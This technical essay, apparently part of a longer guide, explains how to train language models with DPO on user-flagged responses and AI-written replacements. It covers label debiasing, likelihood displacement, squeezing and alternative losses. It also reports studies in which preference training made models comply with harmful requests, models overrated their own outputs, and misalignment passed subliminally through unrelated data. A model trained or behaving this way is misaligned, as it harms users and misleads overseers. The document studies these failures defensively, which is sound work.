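The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. If 6 of the 9 faults the judge flagged were among the 18 that people found, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from reading 345 responses without a judge. If the judge had found 15 of the 18 and raised no false alarms, the estimate would be as precise as one from reading about 1,700.

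Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, applied this idea to the training loss itself. They worked with image generators and pairs of images, some labelled by people and the rest by a model. Their Debiased DPO loss is:

loss = (average loss over all pairs with AI labels) + (average over human-labelled pairs of the loss with the human label − the loss with the AI label)

If people label a random sample, the second part measures how much the AI labels distort the loss and subtracts that distortion. On average, the result equals the loss from a fully human-labelled dataset, however bad the AI labels are.

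The main experiment used 5,000 pairs, with human labels on a quarter of them. An automatic measure of human preference, PickScore, gave these results for the smaller of two image models:

| Training labels | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Human labels on 1,250 pairs only | 21.76 |
| Human labels on all 5,000 pairs | 21.88 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, ordinary DPO | 21.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, Debiased DPO | 21.91 |

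Adding uncorrected AI labels gave slightly worse results than leaving them out, and the correction made them useful. The differences were small, and on a second dataset ordinary DPO with mixed labels did slightly better than the corrected version for this model. No humans judged the finished images.

Pham and colleagues recommend using a separate model to label the pairs, because the model in training may already have learned the human labels in the sample. If it has, its labels will match the human labels, the correction will shrink towards zero, and its errors on the remaining pairs will go uncorrected.

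For flagged data, the "AI label" is the developer's assumption that the replacement is always preferred. People would compare a random sample of pairs, and the developer would use their disagreements with that assumption to correct the loss for the rest. With 300 human labels for 20,000 pairs, each disagreement would carry about 67 times the weight of an ordinary label, so a few careless labels could badly skew the correction. Pham and colleagues' results held up with a weight of over 80, but the team had about 1,200 human labels to average over.

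Nobody seems to have tried this on flagged text. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not fix pairs in which both responses are bad.

### Sending only some items to people

Other methods save human effort by choosing which items people see. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels every pair, and a reward model's scores then help find the pairs the language model probably labelled wrongly. People correct those, and DPO trains on the resulting dataset.

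In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compare each label with an automatic quality score to find doubtful ones. They cite an estimate of $0.67 for a human preference label, against about half a cent to generate a reference answer for scoring. At those prices, 20,000 items would cost about $100 to score automatically and $13,400 to have people label. If people labeled only the most doubtful tenth after automatic scoring, the total would be about $1,440.

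Routing works well when models' uncertainty or disagreement reveals their mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found, for instance, that disagreement between judges helps identify the criteria most affected by self-preference. But routing misses errors that all the models make confidently. If the generator and every judge confidently treat ibuprofen as safe with blood pressure drugs, routing won't send that replacement to a human reviewer.

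A developer should therefore divide human review between doubtful items and a random sample. Reviewing doubtful items yields more corrections per hour, while the random sample can reveal shared errors. The developer should calculate the fault rate only from the random sample, because the doubtful items are likely to be worse than average.

### When checking becomes endorsement

A person who approves a replacement has endorsed it only for the qualities they checked. A pharmacist who confirms the drug advice hasn't necessarily approved the tone.

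At three minutes each, approving 20,000 replacements individually would take 1,000 hours. Individual approval may be worthwhile for a small set of medical answers, and it would take about two working days for a few hundred pairs, such as the 280 used to make Gemma's responses calmer.

For the responses nobody checked, a clean random sample supports the narrower claim that people accepted this generator and filter as good enough for these prompts, with a fault rate probably below 1% by their definition of a fault. This is a form of approval, like a factory inspector passing a batch after testing some of it. If the developer changes the generator, its instructions, the filter or the mix of prompts, that approval no longer holds and the new batch needs a new sample.

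If only models check the responses, a developer could reasonably describe the dataset as "filtered", but calling it "human-approved" would be wrong.

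## Choosing a loss that does not move probability to unintended responses

Even if every replacement is better than the answer it replaces, training can make both less likely. DPO's loss depends only on how far apart the two log-probabilities have moved since training began. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the replacement's log-probability rose by 15 and the flagged answer's fell by 10. The loss would be the same if the replacement's had fallen by 10 and the flagged answer's by 35. The model would then write both answers less often, and the probability they lost would go to other answers, which might not appear in any pair.

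In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the loss falls. This is harmless if the responses that gain probability are about as good, such as rewordings of the chosen response, but it can be very harmful if they are worse. The target distribution doesn't show which responses gain probability during training, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

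*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how large the fall can be. Two responses correctly work out how long a printer takes to print 200 pages, and have similar reward scores of 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred response from −14.3 to −121.5, and that of the other from −43.4 to −443.2. The gap between them grew from 29 to 322, so a developer who watched only the gap would have thought the training was going well.

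### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a very simple setting, where a model reads a statement and says in one word whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned small models on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of words. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

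| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Probability can move to an unintended response because a model scores each token by how well the token's vector lines up with the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves that state in the direction from the vector for "Never" to the vector for "No". That direction may also line up with the vector for "Yes", in which case the score for "Yes" rises too.

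Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors have a single dimension running from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is +1, so a step of size 1 changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +2. This puts "No" further ahead of "Never", as the loss requires. But if the model started with 80% "No", 15% "Yes" and 5% "Never", the step leaves it with 21% "No", 79% "Yes" and under 1% "Never".

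For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, which they call CHES. Let H_c be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected one:

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, each group with a different range of scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and this held without exception on the main dataset. The number of edits separating the two responses in a pair barely predicted the drop.

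This affects the earlier advice to edit flagged responses as little as possible, because the two versions may have very similar internal states after a small edit. A small edit isn't a warning sign in itself, but a developer who uses small edits should calculate the scores, which takes one pass over the data.

### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two moderately safe models refuse unsafe prompts more often. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. Training with DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

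In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal, only weakly raised that of a very similar one, and moved probability towards compliance. Training separately on pairs where neither response was a refusal had the same harmful effect.

Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower similarity scores, so flags for harmful answers are fairly safe to train on if the replacement is a refusal. The danger is greater when people flag refusals. If a user complains that a refusal was preachy and the generator writes a gentler one, both responses are refusals, and thousands of such pairs could weaken the model's safety training.

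Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The filter stopped working when it kept more than about 15% of the pairs. Discarding 85% of the data wastes many human flags if each pair uses one up, though a developer can often keep the flag and generate a less similar replacement.

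### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way training can move probability to unintended responses, called the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a response that is already unlikely, most of the gain in probability goes to whatever was already most likely.

Suppose the current model has four possible answers to the ibuprofen question. Its most likely answer is a warning that opens with praise, and "Yes, that's fine" is down to 1% because users flagged it in an older version. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. One gradient step of size 1 against the flagged answer raises every other answer's logit by that answer's probability, and changes the flagged answer's logit by its probability minus 1. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by e to the power of its logit's change,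 then divided by the sum of these products, which is 1.600.

| Answer | Before | Change in score | Before × e^change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with praise | 0.60 | +0.60 | 1.093 | 0.683 |
| Plain warning | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.405 | 0.253 |
| Alarming warning | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.098 | 0.062 |
| "Yes, that's fine" | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The plain warning loses almost five percentage points, although nobody flagged it. About 90% of what the praising answer gains comes from the two other warnings, since the flagged answer had almost no probability left. After three such steps, the praising answer has a probability of 86%.

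If the flagged answer is instead the likely one, at 60%, the same step lowers its probability to 44% and raises the probabilities of all three others.

This calculation leaves out the chosen response. If the plain warning were the chosen response, DPO would also raise its score. Raising that score by 1 and lowering the rejected response's score by 1 would move the warning's probability from 30% to 54%. The chosen response therefore does not lose probability in this simple setting, but real responses have many tokens. After the two responses first differ, DPO lowers the rejected response's tokens at positions where the chosen response has no token to raise. Those updates also change parameters that all responses share.

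Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of response while training six small models with DPO on ready-made pairs. Chosen responses, rejected responses and rewordings of both became less likely. In one run, the total log-probability of the model's own top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63. They warn that this reinforces a model's initial biases, and say it may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. A habit can therefore grow even if it is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, which the target formula would not predict.

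The size of the effect varies a great deal with the model and dataset. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) ran DPO on the same human comparisons with several models. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.9 for Pythia-410M and 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On another dataset, LLaMA-7B's average rose by 1.1. These are old and fairly small models, so a developer has to measure the effect on their own model.

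### Old flags and other models' flags

Squeezing is worst when the flagged responses are already unlikely under the model being trained. Flags take months to collect, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that users complained about. Many of the flagged responses will be unlikely under the new model, as will most responses flagged in another company's product.

DPO's weighting of pairs gives little protection, because it ignores how likely the responses were at the start. An old flagged response that the model would almost never write gets the same initial weight, 0.5, as one it writes often. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, likewise concludes that the weighting is often too weak when the rejected response is easy to reject.

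The simplest precaution is to calculate the average probability per token of each flagged response under the current model and drop the least likely ones. Jin and colleagues have the current model write new rejected responses, which also avoids the problem, but nobody has flagged those responses. Even recently flagged responses become less likely with every pass over the data, which is a reason to make few passes.

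Ren and Sutherland suggest supervised training on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. After four rounds of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. With harm flags, however, the extra training would first teach the model to write the harmful answers. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, it also didn't stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

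### Comparing the losses

Several losses are designed to limit these problems. In the table, Δ_c and Δ_r are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since training began. The last two columns apply each loss to the two ibuprofen runs from the start of this section. In the healthy run, the replacement's log-probability rises by 15 and the flagged answer's falls by 10. In the displaced run, they fall by 10 and 35, respectively.

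| Loss | Formula | Healthy run | Displaced run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ_c − βΔ_r) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | DPO loss − α log π_θ(y_c) | 105.08 | 130.08 |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ(βΔ_c − βΔ_r − λβ max(0, −Δ_c)) | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Bounded DPO | −log σ(βΔ_c − β log(λe^Δ_r + 1 − λ)) | 0.19 | 1.26 |
| Negative preference optimization | −(2/β) log σ(−βΔ_r) | 6.27 | 0.59 |
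| KTO | [1 − σ(β(Δ_c − z))] + [1 − σ(β(z − Δ_r))] | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Gate-DPO | −log σ(βΔ_c − gβΔ_r) | 0.19 | 1.30 |

Here β is 0.1, α is 1, and λ is 2.5 for DPO-Positive and 0.5 for bounded DPO. The text below explains g and z, which is 0 in the example. Values in different rows aren't comparable, but within each row, a useful loss should be higher for the displaced run. DPO gives both runs the same loss, and negative preference optimization gives the displaced run a lower loss.

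**A likelihood term** adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the added term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does at common settings (β = 0.1 and α = 1). When they trained a small model for 100 passes over a small dataset, the probability of the chosen responses went towards 100%. In their calculations, the term failed to fix the problem at smaller values of α.

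Imitating the chosen responses closely may be fine if people have approved them, but otherwise this remedy makes the model more likely to produce responses that nobody approved. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all ChatGPT-written responses as similar, even when their meanings differed, so making one such response more likely probably makes the generator's style more likely in general.

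**DPO-Positive** adds a penalty to DPO's loss only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start of training, so it is the smallest change in the table. It doesn't control where probability goes, though. In a toy experiment by Cho and colleagues, it kept the chosen response close to its starting probability, but responses outside the pair still gained probability.

*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers of a Polish language model tried DPO, KTO and other methods before settling on DPO-Positive. Their annotators had reviewed all the pairs by hand, so their experience is weak evidence about unapproved replacements. They used β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5, but unlike the formula above, theirs doesn't multiply the penalty by β. A developer should check which version a library uses before copying a value of λ.

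**Bounded DPO**, proposed by Cho and colleagues, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and original values. At λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the original value. Lowering the rejected response's probability can then add at most 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to the difference inside σ, compared with 1.0 in the healthy run under DPO. Nearly all further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the chosen response's probability.

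They tested four of the losses on Qwen2.5 models, using the IFEval and GSM8K benchmarks.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO did best throughout, but the gaps are small and each figure comes from a single run. The benchmarks also don't measure whether a model has stopped doing what people flagged. That matters here because all the human evidence is in the flagged half, which bounded DPO nearly removes from the loss.

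**Negative preference optimization** comes from research on making models forget particular text. It uses no chosen response, so it can't teach the model a generator's habits. Its push against the flagged response weakens as that response becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, the push is down to 54% of its initial strength after the response's log-probability falls by 10, and to 6% after it falls by 35. The gradient ascent that Duan and colleagues used as a baseline would keep pushing at full strength. But a weaker push still moves probability to unintended responses. Nothing in the loss supports good answers, so developers who use it need a separate term to preserve them.

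**KTO** takes single responses labelled good or bad, rather than pairs. It compares each response's Δ with a baseline, z, which estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. The table shows the sum of the terms for one good and one bad response. Because KTO doesn't need pairs, a developer can skip the generator and use answers that people approved for the good examples. Those approvals can mislead too, as the GPT-4o update showed. Razin and colleagues list KTO among the methods that researchers still need to test for likelihood displacement.

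**Gate-DPO.** Mouiche and Bahi reduce the push against a rejected response once it is already unlikely. They multiply its part of the loss by a gate:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the rejected response's average probability per token (a geometric mean). The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.5 when s is 0.10, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. If "Yes, that's fine" has five tokens, s is about 0.30 at its initial log-probability of −6, so the gate is open. When the log-probability falls to −16, s is 0.04 and the gate is almost closed.

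Unlike DPO's weighting, the gate depends on how likely the response is now, so it reduces the push against an old flag starting with the first update. The next table shows changes in average log-probability for Pythia-410M. IPO and Cal-DPO are other DPO variants that aim for a limited gap or reward instead of an ever larger one.

| Method | Gap | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
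| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO produced the largest gap between chosen and rejected responses and did the most damage to everything else. Gating raised the probability of the chosen responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. The evidence that it improves answers is weaker. GPT judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts, and the researchers haven't yet tested the method with people or on standard benchmarks.

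Gating has a less obvious drawback when nobody has approved the chosen responses. Because the gap between chosen and rejected responses grows more slowly, the loss stays higher for longer and keeps raising the chosen response's probability. On the second dataset, the change for Pythia-410M's chosen responses was −7.3 under DPO and +11.8 with gating. If those responses contain a generator's habits, the model may learn more of those habits.

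DPO-Positive seems a sensible first choice for flagged data because it leaves DPO unchanged unless the chosen responses become less likely. Gating makes more sense when many of the flags are old. A strong likelihood term or bounded DPO is easier to justify once people have checked the chosen responses. No one has compared these losses on human flags with generated replacements, so this advice is based on the formulas and on results from other kinds of data.

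### What to log during training

Many training tools plot the gap between chosen and rejected responses, or the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. Both can improve throughout a run that is going wrong. A developer should set aside a few hundred prompts and record these quantities separately, at the start and at regular intervals:

- the log-probability of the chosen responses
- the log-probability of the rejected responses, and their average probability per token
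- the log-probability of unrelated responses, meaning acceptable answers that appear in neither half of the data
- the log-probability of the model's own top choice at each position
- a sample of new answers, including the refusal rate on harmful prompts

Ren and Sutherland used 500 prompts and measured response probabilities every 25 updates. For each prompt, they included rewordings of both responses, an answer to a different question, and a random string of words. If the chosen response becomes less likely but its rewordings become more likely, the displacement is probably harmless. If both become less likely while the probability of the model's most likely output rises quickly, training is squeezing probability onto that output.

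Measuring only at the end of training can miss the best point to stop. In the image-and-text models tested in *ACPO* (2026), the probability of the chosen responses rose briefly under DPO, then declined after about 1,000 steps. Plotting old and new flags separately also helps, since an average over both can hide a collapse among the old ones.

The sampled answers are necessary because log-probabilities cover only the responses the developer thought to track. In the refusal experiment, the log-probabilities would have shown that refusals were becoming less likely, but someone had to read or classify new answers to find out that the model was complying with harmful requests instead.

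## Testing whether training has amplified the model's habits

Developers track refusal rates because they know refusals matter, but a habit that nobody thought to track can grow unnoticed for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often, without the drop in an evaluation score that usually reveals a fault.

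The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other personalities. A generator that overuses a phrase could spread it to another model in much the same way, although OpenAI's case didn't involve training on flagged responses.

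### Defining amplification

Training has amplified a habit if the habit is more common or stronger afterwards, on prompts unrelated to the flags, by more than run-to-run noise can explain. For a habit that the developer can count:

amplification = rate after training − rate before training

A change on prompts like the flagged ones may be what people wanted. If users flagged answers that left out drug interactions, the model should give more warnings about medicines. But if it also starts adding warnings to pasta recipes, training has amplified the habit of warning.

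Two runs with the same settings still produce different models, for example when the pairs come in a different order. This is run-to-run noise. Suppose a developer trains five copies of a model, and the share of answers that open with praise changes by +6, +1, −2, +9 and +3 percentage points. A developer who had trained only the fourth copy would have reported a rise of 9 points. The average change across all five is +3.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +9, so these runs don't establish that training amplified the praise.

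### Training models on their own outputs, round after round

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models a trait, trained new models on those models' outputs, and repeated the process to see whether the trait grew.

Roe and colleagues used seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for human nature, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which here meant giving reckless financial advice. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplified if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the score of the model they had first given the trait.

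In the table, the first model is the one from before any of this training.

| Training | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on chat answers | The first model | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
| Supervised, on free-form documents | The first model | Amplified in 12 of 270 trials |
| Supervised, on free-form documents | The previous round's model | No clear amplification |
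| DPO | The previous round's model | Strong for bliss and lucky, moderate for contempt, minimal for misalignment |
| DPO | The first model | Mostly no amplification |

Supervised training rarely amplified a trait, and small changes in the setup could prevent it. The lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and then trained on 30 or 40 answers per round. When they planted it with 26 examples instead, it almost disappeared by the sixth round. Larger datasets made traits more stable, and the bliss trait lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

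Roe and colleagues also repeated the chat experiments that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. When they kept the original model with the planted trait, 43 of 170 repeats amplified it. When they planted the trait again from scratch, only 1 of 170 did. The second figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models never picked up the trait properly and so had little to amplify. But even with the original model, most repeats failed to amplify the trait, so someone who ran one of these experiments only once could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

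The DPO experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers planted each trait with 100 pairs. In each later round, the latest model wrote the chosen responses, the first model wrote the rejected ones, and training made one pass over 40 to 160 pairs. Each of these rounds started from the latest model's weights and used that model as the reference model.

The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round, and in some runs it became extreme. The early scores were very close to the first model's, so the growth began with a difference that the judge could barely detect. Testing only the first round could therefore miss it.

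### What happened to the writing

In the supervised runs, amplification usually made the text much less coherent. One lucky model ended up writing little except luck-related emojis. Roe and colleagues consider this a natural deterrent because nobody would release such a model.

The DPO models had much better coherence scores, which fell only slightly in most runs but sharply in three runs with low β and at least 120 pairs per round. By the fourth round, however, their sentences had become much shorter on average. A bliss model answered a question about panic with a string of short sentences, including "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Each sentence is grammatical, so a judge may give the answer a good coherence score, but counting characters per sentence would reveal the change.

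The loss of coherence protects even less against milder habits, because a model could open every answer with praise and still write coherent text.

### Comparing the results with the target formula

The target formula predicts amplification in both DPO set-ups when β is below 1, so the restarted runs need an explanation. In those runs, the first model was both the reference model and the source of the rejected responses, and the latest model wrote the chosen ones. The target is:

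π_new ∝ π_first × [π_latest / π_first]^(1/β)

When the weights carry over, the latest model is the reference model, so the target becomes:

π_new ∝ π_latest × [π_latest / π_first]^(1/β)

Let L be the logarithm of how many times higher the odds of the trait are in the latest model than in the first one. Assuming that the trait is unrelated to everything else in the responses, a round at the optimum changes L as follows:

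- restarted: L becomes L/β
- carried over: L becomes L × (1 + 1/β)

Suppose the trait appears in 10% of the first model's answers and 12% of the latest model's. At β = 0.1, one round of training to the optimum would raise the rate to 46% if it restarted from the first model's weights and to 51% if it continued from the latest model's. The formula predicts almost the same result for both, but Roe and colleagues found a large difference.

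Stopping training far short of the optimum could produce that difference. Suppose each round adds k × L to the log-odds of the model it starts from. At the optimum, k would be 1/β, but in a short run it may be well below 1. A restarted round then gives k × L, while a carried-over round gives (1 + k) × L. If k is 0.5, L halves with every restarted round and grows by half with every carried-over round. After five rounds, the trait is back to about 10% of answers in the restarted runs and up to 34% in the others.

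The runs were short, with only 20 to 80 updates per round (40 to 160 pairs, at two pairs per update). Only one restarted set-up amplified a trait. It used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, both of which should let training move the model further. Even there, the score stopped rising after the second round, as expected if k was close to 1.

Another result fits this explanation less well. Roe and colleagues raised the learning rate in restarted runs by up to 30 times, which should also have moved the models further, but they saw little amplification, and the models trained at high learning rates were mostly incoherent. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a few very large updates aren't equivalent to many small ones. A better test would repeat the restarted runs with small updates until the loss on unseen pairs stopped falling.

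Until someone does that, a developer shouldn't treat restarting alone as protection. In Geng and colleagues' delta learning experiment, a single round of DPO made bold headings far more common. Training on tens of thousands of pairs could also get much closer to the target than Roe and colleagues' runs did.

### What this means for flagged responses

Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as chosen responses to represent users who consistently prefer newer models. Nobody flagged the rejected responses, and they weren't necessarily bad.

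The closest equivalent with flags occurs when a developer keeps using complaints about an old model while the newest model writes the replacements. The pairs then contain every difference between the two models, including differences that no user cared about. Using flags on a slightly newer model may not solve this. When Roe and colleagues took the rejected responses from a model only one version older than the one that wrote the chosen responses, the lucky trait still grew.

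The risk should be lower if people flag the newest model's answers and the same model writes the replacements, since habits that don't affect flagging then largely cancel out. Real flags also identify a fault for training to correct, so the model's habits may make up a smaller part of the difference between the two responses. Roe and colleagues' experiments can't show how much smaller.

### Models that refine and judge their own work

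A generator can also become more biased towards its own answers before any training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences, criticise their translations and rewrite them up to ten times. A model kept a rewrite only if it scored the new version higher. Self-bias was the model's score minus the true score, with both scores on a scale from −25 to 0.

A graduate student checked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations at the start and end of the process. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6, and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6. The translations hadn't measurably improved, but they had become more fluent according to an automatic measure.

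Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model chose the best of several answers. LLaMA2-7B overrated its single answers by 8.75 points and its favourites out of 32 by 20.9. Some of this would happen with any unreliable judge, even if the model didn't favour its own style, because the highest of 32 scores is more likely to be an overestimate. Either way, when a developer has the model choose replacements like this, its score for the winner becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows.

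Feedback on errors from an outside scoring model with access to the correct translation greatly reduced self-bias and improved the translations. The models in this study are several generations old, and larger ones were less affected, so the numbers may not apply to current models.

### Political bias in successive versions of GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found much clearer amplification under supervised training than Roe and colleagues did. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own versions of the articles, and they trained the next generation of the model on those versions.

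A classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before any fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. Mixing in 10% of the human articles brought it down to 41.89% by the tenth generation. But when the researchers started with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though they kept adding human articles. The human articles were one-sided, so adding them reinforced the bias.

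The text generation method may explain part of the contrast with Roe and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which normally means taking the most likely next token every time. This can turn a 55% preference for one phrase into 100% of the output. The later articles were also largely incoherent, and the classifier was trained on human journalism, so its labels for them may not mean much.

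Research on demographic bias has also compared restarting a model with continually updating it. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that bias grew more strongly and steadily when researchers kept updating the same model than when they regenerated the data for each iteration. The bias appeared while general test scores were still stable, so those scores would not have revealed it.

### Habits that pass through unrelated data

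Reading the chosen responses may not reveal every habit they can teach. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output in the wrong format and trained another copy of the model on the rest. That copy became much more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. The researchers also passed on misalignment this way, and neither they nor their classifier models could reliably detect the traits in the data.

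The student model usually picked up the teacher's traits only when both came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues prove that when two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. This is a concern when a developer's generator is an instructed copy of the model in training.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned open models with LoRA, which reduces computation by training small additional matrices instead of all the model's weights. Transfer was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

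The measured change also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. A developer who tests with only one system prompt could therefore miss most of a change.

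Preference data can carry traits too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a biased judge choose among number sequences that a neutral model had generated. Training the model on those choices with DPO was enough to shift its favourite animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes preference pairs that looked unrelated to sycophancy or misalignment but still taught those traits to several models. A researcher had selected those pairs to have that effect, so the effect of ordinary data will probably be much weaker.

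### How post-training shapes opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied opinions using survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually disagree. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and varied the share, from 0% to 100%, of training examples that gave each group's answer.

Every training method tested made the model more one-sided than its data. The effect was strongest for supervised training and for sequences of methods that ended with DPO. The results held with different random seeds and when training updated all the weights. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

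This doesn't contradict Roe and colleagues' finding that supervised training rarely amplifies traits, because they compare a model with an earlier model, while Liu and colleagues compare it with its training data. Suppose a model opens 30% of its answers with praise, and the replacement answers in its training data do so 60% of the time. If the trained model reaches 55%, training has amplified the model's earlier habit but not the habit in the data. A developer should record both comparisons, since the comparison with the data shows whether the trained model has the habit more often than the generator.

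Training with DPO on balanced data may not remove an amplified habit. In the same study, a second round of supervised training on balanced data brought models back to the middle, whatever their previous opinions, but DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. To undo a strong preference with DPO, the researchers needed data in which the opposing group had a clear majority. The target formula also predicts this. If the next batch of pairs is neutral about praise, it therefore won't push the model further towards praise, but it won't undo the effect of an earlier batch either.

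### A test plan

Before training, the developer can list the habits to test for, starting with features whose rates differ between the chosen and rejected responses, such as length, formatting, praise and hedging. The list should also include known biases of the generator and filter. Sycophancy under pressure should be on it too; Blank and colleagues found that ordinary reading of the pairs didn't reveal it.

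A more automatic way to find candidates is to search for a system prompt that makes the model's preferences fit the pairs as closely as possible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* uses such a method, called SALVE, to put traits hidden in preference data into words.

Listing the habits in advance matters because a developer who checks enough features will probably find one that seems to have changed. With 20 unrelated habits and the usual 5% threshold, at least one false alarm is likely even if training changed nothing. Dividing the threshold by 20, to 0.25%, is a simple correction. Someone should still read the outputs for surprises such as goblins, but test any new suspicion on fresh prompts.

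**Train a baseline on approved responses.** Some habits may change under any preference training. To separate these changes from the effect of unapproved responses, the developer trains another copy on the same prompts and flagged responses, with chosen responses that people have approved. Everything else stays the same. The results might look like this:

| Model | Answers that open with praise |
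|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| Trained on human-approved responses | 34% |
| Trained on unapproved replacements | 41% |

Training on the replacements amplified the praise by 11 percentage points. About 4 of those points would have appeared with approved responses too, so the developer can attribute the other 7 to using unapproved ones.

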